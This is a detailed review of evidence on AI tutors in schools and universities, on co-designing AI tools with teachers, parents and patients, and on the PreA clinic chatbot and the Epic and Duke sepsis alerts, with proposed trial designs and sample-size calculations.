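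A trial at a large US public university makes instructors' knowledge look more important. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, followed 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors. In courses where only some sections had access to an AI tutor, final grades were 0.37 SD lower in the sections with access, and participation in the course website was 0.90 SD lower. Students whose parents had not been to university lost more. Across all courses, grades were 0.29 SD lower, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The 19-university team classes this tutor as centrally designed.

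However, the two trials differ in more than who designed the tool. One measured learning with supervised exams and the other with final grades, which usually include coursework. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) compares what appears to be the same undergraduate trial with another by the same researcher, which found tentative signs that a little AI practice in mathematics might help struggling middle-school pupils. Age, subject and how students use a tool may matter as much as who designed it.

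A ready-made tool can also produce a gain as large as the instructors' tools did. Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation*, tested an AI tutor called Medly with English pupils revising science. For four weeks, pupils either did a set Medly activity of about 30 minutes or spent the same time revising any other way they liked. Those assigned to Medly scored 13.95 out of 35 on a final test, against 11.39 for the others, a gain of 0.33 SD (0.18 to 0.48). Of the 929 pupils who started, 285 did not take the final test, and more of them came from the group without Medly, so the estimate could be somewhat too high or too low. Still, the result suggests that teachers don't have to design the AI for it to produce a gain of this size.

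The number of studies that could settle such questions is growing quickly. Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counts 52 papers with good evidence of cause and effect, up from 20 in March. Only five of the new studies of tools for students took place in US schools, and the review warns against generalising widely from them.

Students influenced the design of the tools in the 19-university trial only indirectly. Instructors could read the chat logs and adjust the AI during the term, and students gave their opinions at the end. Of the students who suggested improvements, 23% wanted harder and more varied practice questions, and 20% wanted a closer match with the course. Every instructor had taught the course before and could have asked a few former students for this advice before building the tools.

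### A chatbot that did the students' work

The clearest evidence of harm comes from a Turkish high school. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; published in a journal in 2025), Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 students different kinds of help with mathematics. Teachers' worries about students copying homework answers helped prompt the study, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, and one of the researchers was a mathematics teacher.

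*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, describes the method in detail. About 50 classes attended four 90-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students worked through practice problems, then took a test without books or computers. The researchers randomly assigned classes to one of three kinds of help during practice: books and notes, a plain chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4, or a GPT-4 tutor with safeguards.

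For the tutor with safeguards, the school's teachers supplied the correct solution to every problem, common student mistakes, and advice on responding to them. The tutor was also instructed to give hints and never the whole answer. Applying the researchers' estimates to the average scores of the group with books gives these results out of 100.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Test score without help |
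|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28 | 32 |
| Plain chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| Tutor with safeguards | 65 | 32 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% but lowered test scores by 17%, or about 0.2 SD. The tutor with safeguards raised practice scores by 127% and had almost no effect on test scores, so the safeguards prevented the harm but did not improve learning.

The plain chatbot was right only 51% of the time when Bastani and colleagues asked it for the answer to each problem ten times. But students did not do clearly worse on the test topics where it had made more mistakes, so wrong answers explain little of the loss in test scores. Students' most common message was "What is the answer?", which suggests that they were copying instead of practising.

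The trial tested the teachers' material and the hints-only rule together, so it cannot separate their effects. If copying caused the harm, most of the protection probably came from the rule, which a developer could have written without asking a teacher. The teachers' solutions better explain the very high practice scores. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics than GPT-4 did, so a team designing a tutor now should use its teachers' time more to learn where pupils go wrong and which hints help than to collect correct answers.

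Students who used the plain chatbot did not realise they had learned less, and those who used the safeguarded tutor wrongly thought they had done better on the test. These students might well have chosen to keep both tools if the researchers had asked them in a workshop. Pupils can say when a hint confuses them or a reply is too long, but a team needs to test them without AI to find out whether they have learned anything.

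### Safeguards that help and safeguards that do not

Students can learn less with an AI tutor if they must read alone before using it, though this safeguard sounds sensible and many teachers would choose it in a design session. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, randomly assigned 334 university students to a textbook alone, a textbook with an AI tutor they could use only after reading by themselves, or a textbook with a tutor they could use throughout. Access to a tutor raised test scores by 0.23 SD, and unlimited access worked better than making students read first. This does not contradict the Turkish result, because the rule restricted when students could ask for help, not whether the tutor would do their work.

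The structure around a chatbot, such as the order of problems, may matter more than how the chatbot talks to students. Knowledge at Wharton's *How Personalized AI Tutors Can Help Students Learn* describes a later experiment involving Hamsa Bastani, who co-led the Turkish trial. Every student had an AI tutor. One group worked through problems from easy to hard. For the other group, an algorithm chose each next problem based on students' performance and their conversations with the tutor. The group with personalised problems scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher on the exam.

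In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the researchers also varied the tutor's teaching style at random. Some students got a tutor that asked them to explain their reasoning, some got structured practice with immediate feedback, and some got a friendly "learning buddy". Style made no detectable difference, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule one out. In design sessions, teachers' knowledge of which problem a struggling pupil should try next may be more valuable than their opinions about how a tutor should talk. Similarly, in the trials of health games, co-designed games did better when users had worked on the challenge than when they had worked on the characters.

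In a mathematics experiment reported in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) found that requiring students to get three answers in a row right did not by itself improve their later test results. Combining that requirement with an AI tutor looked more promising, but the gains were only marginally significant and mostly on material students had already practised.

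### Designing with schoolteachers, before and after chatbots

Researchers were designing AI with schoolteachers before language models were widely available. In the late 2010s, Kenneth Holstein and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University worked with teachers whose pupils practised mathematics on an older kind of AI tutor. When the researchers asked which superpowers would help them do their job, the teachers said they wanted to know what each pupil was thinking and who was stuck. This led the researchers to build Lumilo, smart glasses that display a symbol above a pupil's head, for example when the pupil is struggling or misusing the hints.

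In a trial with 286 middle-school pupils in 18 classes, pupils learned more when their teacher wore Lumilo glasses than when the teacher wore no glasses or simpler ones without the detailed analysis. Weaker pupils benefited most, which narrowed the gap with stronger pupils. The comparison with simpler glasses makes it less likely that novelty explains the gain. The trial is good evidence for the tool, but Holstein's team did not compare it with a version designed without teachers.

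Colleague AI, a commercial platform, now offers a similar service for chatbots by summarising the questions a class keeps asking. *AI as a Teaching Partner* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2025) describes a seven-week pilot in which teachers in Washington State helped to develop it. Of the 25 teachers who joined, four left at the start because they lacked time. The other 21 taught more than 600 pupils in grades 6 to 12, in subjects including mathematics, Spanish and marine biology.

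The researchers asked teachers for 5 to 10 hours a week, or between 735 and 1,470 hours altogether, and paid them. Teachers spent this time on weekly meetings, planning and their own lessons. They tried four features:

- a discussion partner that follows a teacher's instructions
- software that marks work and comments on it
- an open-ended tutor
- reports on what pupils ask and where they struggle

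The pilot led to several changes in the product. Teachers described the discussion partner, then called "AI Discussion", as an assistant, so the company renamed it "Teaching Aide". The team rewrote the tutor's instructions so that it would question pupils more and move them through a task. It also added two clickable suggestions for next steps after each of the tutor's replies. Teachers asked for other changes, such as shorter replies, a switch between "coach" and "explain", and ready-made instructions to adapt. Liu and colleagues record these as requests, not as changes already made.

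The teachers had much more control over their own lessons than over the product. Eighteen of them wrote instructions for 114 discussions, and one began to find that pupils would take part if they could answer just one of the AI's many questions. Teachers could also refuse a feature, and three turned down the discussion partner because it did not fit their plans. The pilot was co-design in the classroom, but the company decided what to change in the software, so the teachers' role there was closer to consultation.

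Marking caused the most trouble. For example, a marine biology teacher set an assessment out of 10 marks, and the AI scored some pupils out of 20. Most teachers ignored the scores and used the written comments as a first draft. Among the 13 teachers who reported on marking, 57% found the comments useful and 18% called them incorrect or misleading.

The pilot relied on teachers' reports and the platform's records. The researchers did not observe lessons or measure learning. Four of the nine authors work for Colleague AI, which has an interest in a good result. Teachers who used the discussion partner several times reported better engagement, but those who had a bad first lesson may have stopped using it. The pilot is a useful account of what teachers notice when they use a tool for weeks, and of how much time that takes.

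Even a tool that teachers like can be bad for pupils. *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026) reports one of the first randomised trials of AI in teaching, which found that teachers' use of it can undermine learning. Students found the AI-assisted classes less interesting, enjoyable and important. A teacher with 150 essays to mark has good reason to want faster feedback, but only pupils can tell a design team that they have stopped trying because nobody seems to read their work.

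### What schools ask parents

Parents are largely missing from this evidence. The Turkish trial, the Medly trial and the Colleague AI pilot all involved children, but none reports giving parents a part in the design. The LearnLM trial doesn't report this either, although its tutors had a say over every message.

Schools do not always ask parents for consent. In the Medly trial, headteachers gave it on behalf of their schools. Harrison and colleagues argue that asking every parent for a signature can bias a study, because some families are less likely to reply. That is a fair reason not to ask when the activity is half an hour of revision a week. In the United States, a company needs a parent's consent before it collects personal data online from a child under 13, but a school can often give this consent for educational use. A parent may therefore learn about an AI tutor only when her child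 uses it at home.

Consent lets parents accept or refuse a finished tool, but it does not give them a say in the design. A school could accept the headteacher's consent for the whole class and still invite six parents to spend an evening trying the AI tutor and discussing what it records.

Involving families matters more when a tool uses recordings of children. *ClassMind* (Qu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) presents software that analyses videos of whole lessons and gives the teacher feedback. The researchers surveyed 75 teachers and interviewed another six teachers and coaches. In the survey, 72% of teachers were comfortable with AI commenting on their lesson plans, but 52% were uncomfortable with it analysing how they interact with students. The researchers used teachers' views to set goals for the feedback, such as a supportive tone and links to moments in the video. Those goals improve the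 feedback but don't address teachers' discomfort with the analysis itself. The researchers also did not survey or interview any parents or pupils, so the children in the videos had no one to raise the issue for them.

### What families can see and control

AI-written reports on pupils can mislead parents. Colleague AI's reports are meant partly to help teachers talk to parents about progress. Teachers rated 66% of the reports on individual pupils as completely accurate, but several noticed that when curious pupils tested the AI's limits instead of doing the task, the software tended to describe them as less engaged and in need of extra help. A teacher who knows the child will recognise the mistake, but a parent reading the report alone may worry needlessly. Teachers should check these reports before sending them home.

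One instructor in the 19-university trial said that students ask a chatbot things they are embarrassed to ask in class. A pupil may stop doing so if her parents can read every message. For most families, a weekly list of topics practised would be more useful than a transcript.

The only parents who helped with design in these studies were two who teach their children at home. They were among 15 educators interviewed by Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) for *Configuring AI for Exploratory Learning*, a study of AI that helps pupils explore careers. In sessions of up to an hour, participants watched a video of possible features, then arranged their own design on a digital whiteboard. They wanted to decide when a pupil's activity should count as evidence about her, whether the software should keep that information, who should receive it and what should happen next. They resisted recommendations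 that gave a passing interest too much weight, so an hour on a nursing simulation should not fill a 12-year-old's screen with nursing courses.

All 15 worked in one Midwestern city, none of them used a working tool, and one of the two parents was a former teacher. Their questions are still a good starting point for a school. For a homework tutor, the school could divide the decisions as follows.

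| Decision | Who makes it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the tutor may give final answers | The teacher | Students do not notice when copying has cost them learning |
| Whether a child uses the tutor at all | The parent and the child | Colleague AI's teachers prepared a version of each activity without AI, so refusing is practical |
| How long conversations stay on file and who can read them | The school, with a group of parents and pupils | Parents' wish to know conflicts with pupils' willingness to ask |
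| What goes into a report for home | The teacher, after checking it | Software can mistake curiosity for disengagement |
| What a child with a special education plan should practise | The team that writes the plan, including the parents | The goals belong to one child, not to the class |

### Special education and learning at home

In US special education, federal law makes parents members of the team that writes their child's individualised education programme, which sets out goals and support. The team's meetings would be a good place to decide whether an AI tool suits the child, what the child should practise with it and when an adult should step in. Few commercial tools are likely to make this easy, because companies sell one product to a whole district and each plan covers a single child.

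These studies contain very little evidence on AI in special education. In the Colleague AI pilot, a middle-school special education teacher held 26 AI discussions with the same group of pupils in one week, to adapt the mathematics to each pupil. That was the most of any teacher, and the average was about six. This frequent use shows that the teacher found the tool useful, but nobody measured what the pupils learned. Many pupils in the pilot found that the AI's replies were too long and that it asked too many questions, which is likely to be a greater barrier for children who have difficulty reading or concentrating. Developers should therefore test the length and pace of replies with these children before anyone else, and ask their parents how the children show that they have had enough.

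Teachers supervised the tools in most of these projects, but a parent who teaches her child at home sets the work, watches the child and judges the result herself, often without being an expert in the subject. The safeguarded tutor in Turkey relied on teachers to supply solutions and common mistakes for every problem. Few parents could do that for algebra, so a tool for home use should come with this material already written by teachers. The parent can then choose the topics, limit the time and decide whether the tutor may ever show a full solution.

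The parent also needs a way to find out whether the tutor is working, because the Turkish students showed that a child can enjoy a tutor, finish every exercise and still overestimate how much she has learned. Once a week, the parent could give the child five similar problems to do on paper, without the tablet.

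## Testing whether co-design made a better tool

A weekly paper test shows a parent whether her child is learning from an AI tutor, but not whether teachers' help with the design made the tutor better. Almost no study of these tools measures the effect of co-design. Neither the 19-university trial nor the P&P Care trial compared its tools with ones that developers had built alone for the same job. The developers of PreA came closer by building a second version with another method and comparing the two.

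### How people shaped PreA

Many patients in China go straight to a large hospital without seeing a family doctor, so the specialist has no referral letter and only a few minutes to find out what is wrong. PreA does part of the family doctor's job by asking about the patient's symptoms and history on a phone, by voice or text, and then writing a report for the specialist. Like P&P Care, it runs on GPT-4o mini and suggests one to three possible diagnoses.

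The researchers could have trained the model on their recordings of local consultations. As they recall in *Why building AI for healthcare requires stakeholders, not just a dataset*, a community health worker at a workshop warned that "you will just teach it our old problems". The researchers decided instead to shape the chatbot mainly through instructions, in two cycles.

In the first cycle, 120 patients and carers, 36 community health workers, 15 doctors and 38 nurses from 11 provinces tried to provoke harmful, biased or unhelpful replies, and the team revised the instructions in response. Tao and colleagues trace several features to the people involved. Participants wanted a conversation of eight to ten exchanges. Primary care doctors suggested which questions yield the most information, and their suggestions roughly halved the length of the conversation in a pilot, to under four minutes.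 The workshops also showed that ordinary records often leave out a patient's other illnesses, so the report includes them.

As in the P&P Care project, the second cycle used simulated patients with the difficulties that participants had described. The team generated 600 profiles, refined PreA on 300 of them and kept the other 300 for a later test. Two primary care doctors, two specialists and a graduate student trained in AI ethics scored the conversations on criteria from the co-design work, such as clarity and friendliness. Patients and nurses therefore influenced this cycle only through the difficulties and criteria they supplied earlier.

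### The trial

Between February and April 2025, the researchers recruited patients and carers in the waiting rooms of two hospitals in western China and randomly assigned them to three groups. They analysed results for 2,069 people, who saw 111 specialists in 24 disciplines. One group of 691 people used PreA by themselves, another of 689 used it with an assistant on hand, and a third of 689 did not use it. Nobody who had helped design PreA took part.

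Consultations were 28.7% shorter for people who had used PreA by themselves, averaging 3.14 minutes compared with 4.41 minutes for those who had not. Doctors rated how much the report helped them coordinate care at 3.69 out of 5 with PreA and 1.73 without it. Patients rated the ease of communicating with the doctor at 3.99 with PreA and 3.44 without it.

Consultations were just as short when an assistant had helped patients use PreA, averaging 3.17 minutes. The published averages imply an interval of about −0.30 to 0.24 minutes for the difference, so the assistant probably changed the length by less than 20 seconds either way. This is good evidence that patients who can use a phone do not need someone beside them. The comparison does not show that PreA could run without a clinician, because the assistant gave technical help and did not check the medical content.

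### Who saved time

The consultation is shorter, but the doctor spends part of the time saved reading the report. The patient spends more time overall.

| Average minutes per visit | Without PreA | With PreA | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor reads the report | 0.07 | 0.25 | +0.18 |
| Consultation | 4.41 | 3.14 | −1.27 |
| **Doctor's total** | **4.48** | **3.39** | **−1.09** |
| Patient talks to the chatbot | 0 | 3.51 | +3.51 |
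| **Patient's total, including the consultation** | **4.41** | **6.65** | **+2.24** |

Over 1,000 visits, doctors would save about 18 hours and patients would spend about 37 extra hours. Most patients would have been in the waiting room anyway, where the average wait was about half an hour, so the exchange may suit them. The exchange is harder on patients who struggle to type or have to ask a relative to read the screen.

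The hospital can use the time PreA frees to see more people. Participating doctors saw 28.5 patients a shift, while similar doctors outside the trial saw 24.8. A gap of that size is plausible. At most two-thirds of a participating doctor's patients had used PreA, which would free about 18 minutes in a shift of 25 patients, enough to see up to five more at the trial's pace. However, the researchers matched the two groups by specialty, seniority and shift instead of assigning doctors at random, so the participants may already have been faster.

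### The comparison with local consultations

Before the trial, the researchers tested the health worker's warning. They collected 515 consultations from village clinics and urban health centres, about half of them rural, and fine-tuned a copy of PreA on the transcripts. The original and fine-tuned versions then interviewed the 300 simulated patients that the team had held back, and doctors scored the resulting reports from 1 to 5.

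The version without fine-tuning scored 4.67 for diagnosis, against 2.47 for the fine-tuned version. It also did better on taking a history (4.56 against 3.86) and on choosing tests (4.23 against 2.21). Tao and colleagues conclude that co-design is more effective than passively collecting local data.

The experiment cannot show whether co-design made a better tool, because both versions had the co-designed instructions. To isolate the effect of those instructions, it would need at least one version without them.

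| Diagnosis score | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on 515 consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Co-designed instructions | 4.67 | 2.47 |
| Instructions written by developers alone | Not tested | Not tested |

The top row shows that adding fine-tuning was harmful. The effect of co-design would be the difference between the two rows. If developers working alone had written instructions that scored 4.6, the 209 people in the first cycle would have added almost nothing to the diagnosis score, whereas a score of 3 would mean that co-design had contributed a great deal.

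The recordings were also poor training material. Average consultation times in the 11 provinces ranged from 1.55 to 3.98 minutes, and doctors under that pressure skip questions. An audio recording also misses what a doctor learns by looking at a rash or pressing on an abdomen. The fine-tuned version copied these habits, offering no diagnosis in 90 of the 300 cases and failing to suggest needed tests in 118. If the raters gave those 90 cases the minimum score of 1, the missing diagnoses alone would account for about half of the 2.2-point gap.

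The raters came from the panels that had helped develop PreA, and they used scales from the same project. They did not know which version had written each report, but they could probably guess, because the fine-tuned version often left out basic details such as the patient's age and sex. They agreed closely with one another, which shows that they shared a standard, but raters from outside the project might have had a different one. The simulated patients also came from the same batch the team had used to refine PreA.

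The simulation gives a practical reason not to fine-tune a medical chatbot on raw recordings of rushed consultations. Tao and colleagues call for comparisons using better-quality dialogues, which might produce a much stronger chatbot to compare against.

### Basu's critique and the researchers' answers

In *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Basu (2026) calls the simulation the least rigorous part of the work and treats its result as a hypothesis to test. Basu, a doctor who also works for a health services company, rates the trial more highly but doubts two of its three main outcomes.

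Both of those outcomes are ratings, and the patients knew whether they had used PreA. The doctors did not know whether an assistant had helped, but they could easily tell a full report from the alternative, which contained only the patient's age and sex. Almost any report would seem more helpful than that. Basu also objects to describing the rise from 1.73 to 3.69 as a 113% increase, and prefers to call it about two points on a five-point scale.

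In their paper, Tao and colleagues gave three reasons not to worry much about the problem of blinding. The ratings and the measured times pointed the same way, doctors' notes looked similar in all the groups, and consultations without PreA were about as long as usual.

The last reason is useful because it suggests that doctors did not slow down for patients without a report. The other two are weaker. Doctors can finish sooner and still overrate a tool because it is new, so shorter visits do not confirm the ratings. Similar notes may only mean that doctors hardly used the reports, which they read for about 15 seconds each.

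Basu's most serious objection is that the researchers did not measure whether patients got the right diagnosis, came back with the same problem or came to harm. Their closest measure compared PreA's reports with doctors' notes. The two agreed on the diagnosis in 66.7% of cases and rarely conflicted, but in more than a quarter of cases the doctor had recorded no diagnosis. Raters also scored PreA's diagnoses higher than the doctors' (4.49 against 2.49), but the scores included the cases with blank notes. These results are evidence that PreA keeps fuller records than a hurried doctor, but little evidence of which of them was right.

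Basu also worries that poorer patients could end up talking mostly to software while richer ones keep their time with doctors. Basu sees an early warning in the finding that high-income patients and those in children's departments did not clearly find doctors more attentive after using PreA. But only 131 people across the trial's three groups came from children's departments, so it could easily have missed a benefit there.

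Tencent's WeChat AI group supplied computing and technical support, and Basu notes that the researchers are discussing commercial licences for PreA. An independent team should therefore run the next trial.

### What the reviews compared

Of the 21 reviews of co-design that Kilfoy and colleagues examined, only one pooled results to estimate whether co-design makes digital tools more effective. In that review, DeSmet and colleagues found that health games that users had helped to design did worse than games that users had only tested.

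All 61 evaluations in the review had a control group, but to study user involvement the reviewers had to compare games made by different teams. For changes in behaviour, they had 14 studies of games made with participatory design, four of games that users had only tested and four of games made with no user involvement. The last four averaged a gain of 0.540 SD, with an interval from −0.230 to 1.311. The apparent disadvantage of participation therefore rests on very few trials, and a few unusually good or bad games could have produced it.

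A more encouraging review has the same limitation. *The effectiveness of co-created lifestyle interventions in improving health behaviour*, by Anieto, Dall and colleagues, pooled 16 randomised trials with 2,201 adults who had long-term illnesses. Some programmes were digital, such as text messages after breast cancer treatment, and others were group sessions or workbooks. Within six months, people in the co-created programmes had healthier habits than the comparison groups by 0.49 SD (interval 0.33 to 0.65). After six months or more, the difference was 0.21 SD.

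All 16 trials had a comparison group, but in 14 of them it received usual care, a place on a waiting list or no treatment. The other two offered ordinary teaching and an activity tracker with its app. Anieto and colleagues recommend trials in which co-creation is the only difference between the groups, but in their list no comparison group received a version of the programme designed by experts alone.

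| Review | Studies with outcomes | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|
| DeSmet and colleagues | 61 evaluations, all with a control group | Whether the games work. The effect of involvement comes only from comparing different games |
| Anieto and colleagues | 16 trials, all with a comparison group | Whether co-created programmes beat usual care or little else |
| *Co-Design Practices in Diet and Nutrition Research* | 14 studies | Whether the programmes work, since no study tested the effect of participation |

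In the nutrition review, 13 of the 14 studies reported a significant benefit. A rate that high suggests researchers rarely publish failures. *The Importance of User Involvement* (Fischer, Peine and Östlund, 2019) reviews technology for older people and finds that designers learned from users, adjusted their designs and gave people a stronger sense of participation. It questions the common assumption that involvement always brings benefits.

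### Two alerts in 28 clinics

The nearest precedent for a fair test is a trial of simple electronic alerts with no language model. *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices* (Trinkley, Kroehl and colleagues, 2021) compared two alerts that remind doctors to prescribe a beta-blocker, a drug that helps many people with heart failure live longer. The supplier of the clinics' records software provided one alert. The researchers designed the other after consulting patients and clinicians, and clinicians then tested it repeatedly. The researchers randomly assigned each alert to half of the 28 clinics.

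Clinicians responded to 62% of the co-designed alerts and 29% of the supplier's. They prescribed the drug after 15 of 106 co-designed alerts and after none of the supplier's 59. The researchers stopped the trial early because the supplier's alert had not changed any prescriptions.

Part of the first result comes from how the researchers counted responses. They included any action except dismissing the alert outright, and only the supplier's alert had a dismiss button. The quickest way to close the co-designed alert was to accept it, which prepared a prescription, and two clinicians ordered the drug by mistake. The researchers left those two orders out of the prescription count, so the second result is more convincing. But they randomly assigned whole clinics and then analysed the alerts as if each were independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

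The co-designed alert also used a more accurate list of drugs, showed recent blood pressure and heart rate, and let the doctor order without opening another screen. A good developer might have done all of this without co-design. The trial is therefore more useful for helping a hospital choose between an off-the-shelf alert and one built for its own clinics than for testing co-design.

### A trial that would isolate co-design

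A proper test would compare two ways of building a tool while keeping everything else the same. For a chatbot like PreA, it could work as follows.

1. Recruit small teams of developers with similar experience, and randomly choose half to use co-design and half to work alone.
2. Give every team the same language model, deadline, budget and problem, which is to help patients arrive ready to see a specialist. Co-design teams pay patients, carers and staff out of that budget. The others can spend the money on more development time, published guidelines and simulated patients.
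3. Have a doctor from outside the teams test every finished tool on the same dangerous cases, record the failures as results, and have the team correct them before any patient uses the tool.
4. Freeze the tools and randomly assign each patient to one. Use the same name, screen and report layout for all of them, so that neither patients nor doctors know how a tool was made.
5. Have people with no connection to any team judge the results.

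Equal budgets matter because co-design usually brings extra money and months of extra work, and either could improve a tool. The shared layout deals with Basu's objection to the ratings, since every doctor would receive a full report.

DeSmet and colleagues doubt that such an experiment is practical, because a team may discover only during the design work which features a comparison version should share. This matters less when a trial compares whole design processes instead of trying to match features, because each team can then build whatever it thinks best.

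A greater difficulty is that participants sometimes change the task itself, as the heart-failure patients did when they turned a tool for doctors into one for patients. If every team in a trial has to build a chatbot, participants can't make that kind of change, and the trial would probably underestimate the effect of co-design. Giving teams a problem to solve instead of a product to build reduces this risk. If a co-design team decides that patients need a paper form or a nurse, the trial should test that.

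### How many patients, and how many tools

A modest effect is 0.2 SD, enough to lift an average patient to about the 58th percentile. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

patients. With *d* at 0.2, that is 392 in each group, or 784 altogether. PreA's trial had about 690 in each group, enough to detect 0.15 SD. Tao and colleagues could therefore have compared PreA with a chatbot built by developers alone, without recruiting anyone else, if they had used that chatbot in place of the group with an assistant.

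But a trial with one tool from each method compares two tools. One team may simply be better than the other, and adding patients would only measure that gap more precisely. Suppose that tools made by the same method differ from one another with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale where patients differ by 1. With *k* tools and *N* patients for each method, the variance of the estimated difference between methods is

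2 × 0.1² ÷ k + 2 ÷ N

Adding patients shrinks only the second term. To detect a difference of 0.2 SD with eight tools for each method, the two terms must add up to about 0.0044. The first term is 0.0025, so the second must be 0.0019, which requires about 1,050 patients for each method.

| Tools built by each method | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | No number is enough |
| 6 | About 4,900 |
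| 8 | About 2,100 |
| 10 | About 1,600 |

The figure of 0.1 is a guess, and the answer is sensitive to it, so a pilot with a few teams should check it. Still, eight tools for each method would need about as many patients as PreA's trial did. Making each chatbot a set of instructions for the same model would keep down the cost of building 16. If every team received the $27,126 that the heart-failure hospital budgeted for involving people, the 16 teams would cost about $434,000 before the trial began.

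### Outcomes beyond satisfaction

Patients may enjoy a conversation that misses their most important symptom, so a rating should not be the main outcome.

| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the history (main outcome) | A nurse who has not seen the report interviews the patient in full, and doctors score the report against the nurse's notes |
| Correct diagnosis | Two specialists settle the diagnosis from the patient's records three months later, without seeing the report |
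| Harm | Missed emergencies, needless tests, and return visits within 30 days |
| Who can use the tool | The share of patients who finish, by age, schooling and language |
| Time | Minutes spent by the doctor and by the patient, including reading and typing |

Interviewing 2,100 patients as an independent check would cost a modest $42,000. At 20 minutes each, the interviews would take a nurse 700 hours, and the hospital pays $60 an hour for staff cover.

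The trial would still be too small to rule out rare disasters. If none occurred among 1,050 patients, the true rate could be as high as about three in 1,000.

### A smaller test for one hospital

The heart-failure hospital cannot run 16 teams, but before the first design session it can ask a developer who won't attend any of the sessions to write a version of the text-message tool. The developer gets the same model and as many paid hours as the co-design team spends on its own version. This is cheaper than running 16 teams, and most co-design projects omit it.

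People from outside both groups then write 200 new messages from imaginary patients, some vague, some urgent and some in Spanish. Both versions answer every message, and nurses and carers who took no part in the design score the replies without knowing which version produced them. Because each message produces a pair of replies, 200 messages are enough to detect an average difference of 0.2 standard deviations of the gaps between paired scores.

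The result would apply only to this tool, these sessions and these two sets of developers. If the two versions scored the same, the hospital would still have to consider what the marks don't measure. For example, the sessions might have led it to drop a feature that patients disliked, and marks for the replies alone would not reflect that change.

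## Introducing the tool and keeping people involved after launch

After the heart-failure hospital chooses between its two versions, it still has to get nurses and patients to use the tool. It must also notice if the tool stops working well. Hospitals have long dealt with both tasks when using software that warns staff about sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. About a third of patients who die in US hospitals have sepsis, and early treatment can save lives.

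### A popular alert that performed poorly

In 2018, Epic Systems, whose records software runs in more than half of US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals began using it. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes an independent test on nearly 40,000 hospital stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It also missed two-thirds of cases, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. At these rates, among 1,000 patients, the model would correctly flag about 23 people with sepsis and miss about 46.

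Epic and the Michigan researchers had measured different things. Epic counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and dated the illness from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can do well on that test by detecting that a doctor is already worried. The Michigan researchers left out scores that came after a clinician had stepped in, because the warning was no use by then.

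Results also varied from place to place. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites outside tests with AUCs from 0.47 (worse than guessing) to 0.83. The alert did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Hospitals adopted it anyway, probably because it came with software they already had and because the US government judges them on sepsis.

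Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, after each had fine-tuned the model on its own records.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
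| Score that catches 60% of the cases tested | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out because the tool had no reliable score in time | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site. But if Michigan had copied Emory's setting of 37, it would have caught far fewer than 60% of its cases. The last row also matters because Epic advises ignoring scores in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, and Wong and colleagues left out patients who already had sepsis by then. With those patients included, the alert would catch about 42% of Michigan's cases.

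As of August 2025, 95 organisations used the new version and more than 100 still used the original. Some of those using the original may have tested it and found that it worked well enough locally, but hospitals often switch on such tools without checking.

### How Duke introduced its own alert

Duke University Hospital took a slower route, described in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020). The project began in April 2016, and its tool, Sepsis Watch, went live in November 2018. An earlier warning system at Duke had worn staff out with alarms and had not improved results for patients. The clinicians therefore sent the new alerts to rapid response nurses, who treat worsening patients anywhere in the hospital. A nurse checks the list on a tablet and phones the emergency doctor, who decides whether to treat.

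*Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* describes how clinicians, administrators and data scientists designed the workflow they would carry out, while others built the model. Designers met the nurses repeatedly, and a planned display of risk scores became a tool for managing the work, with separate lists for patients to assess, monitor and treat. The first version let nurses hide a patient for 12 hours, but the second kept every patient visible.

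Duke's team never used the words "artificial intelligence" with staff and always called Sepsis Watch a tool. This may have calmed doctors who feared losing authority, but a hospital should not take the same approach with patients, who need to know when software has written a message.

The work took about 8,000 staff hours, not counting students and trainee doctors. At the $60 an hour that the heart-failure hospital pays for staff cover, those hours would cost about $480,000. Duke had spent an estimated $220,000 on an earlier, simpler model.

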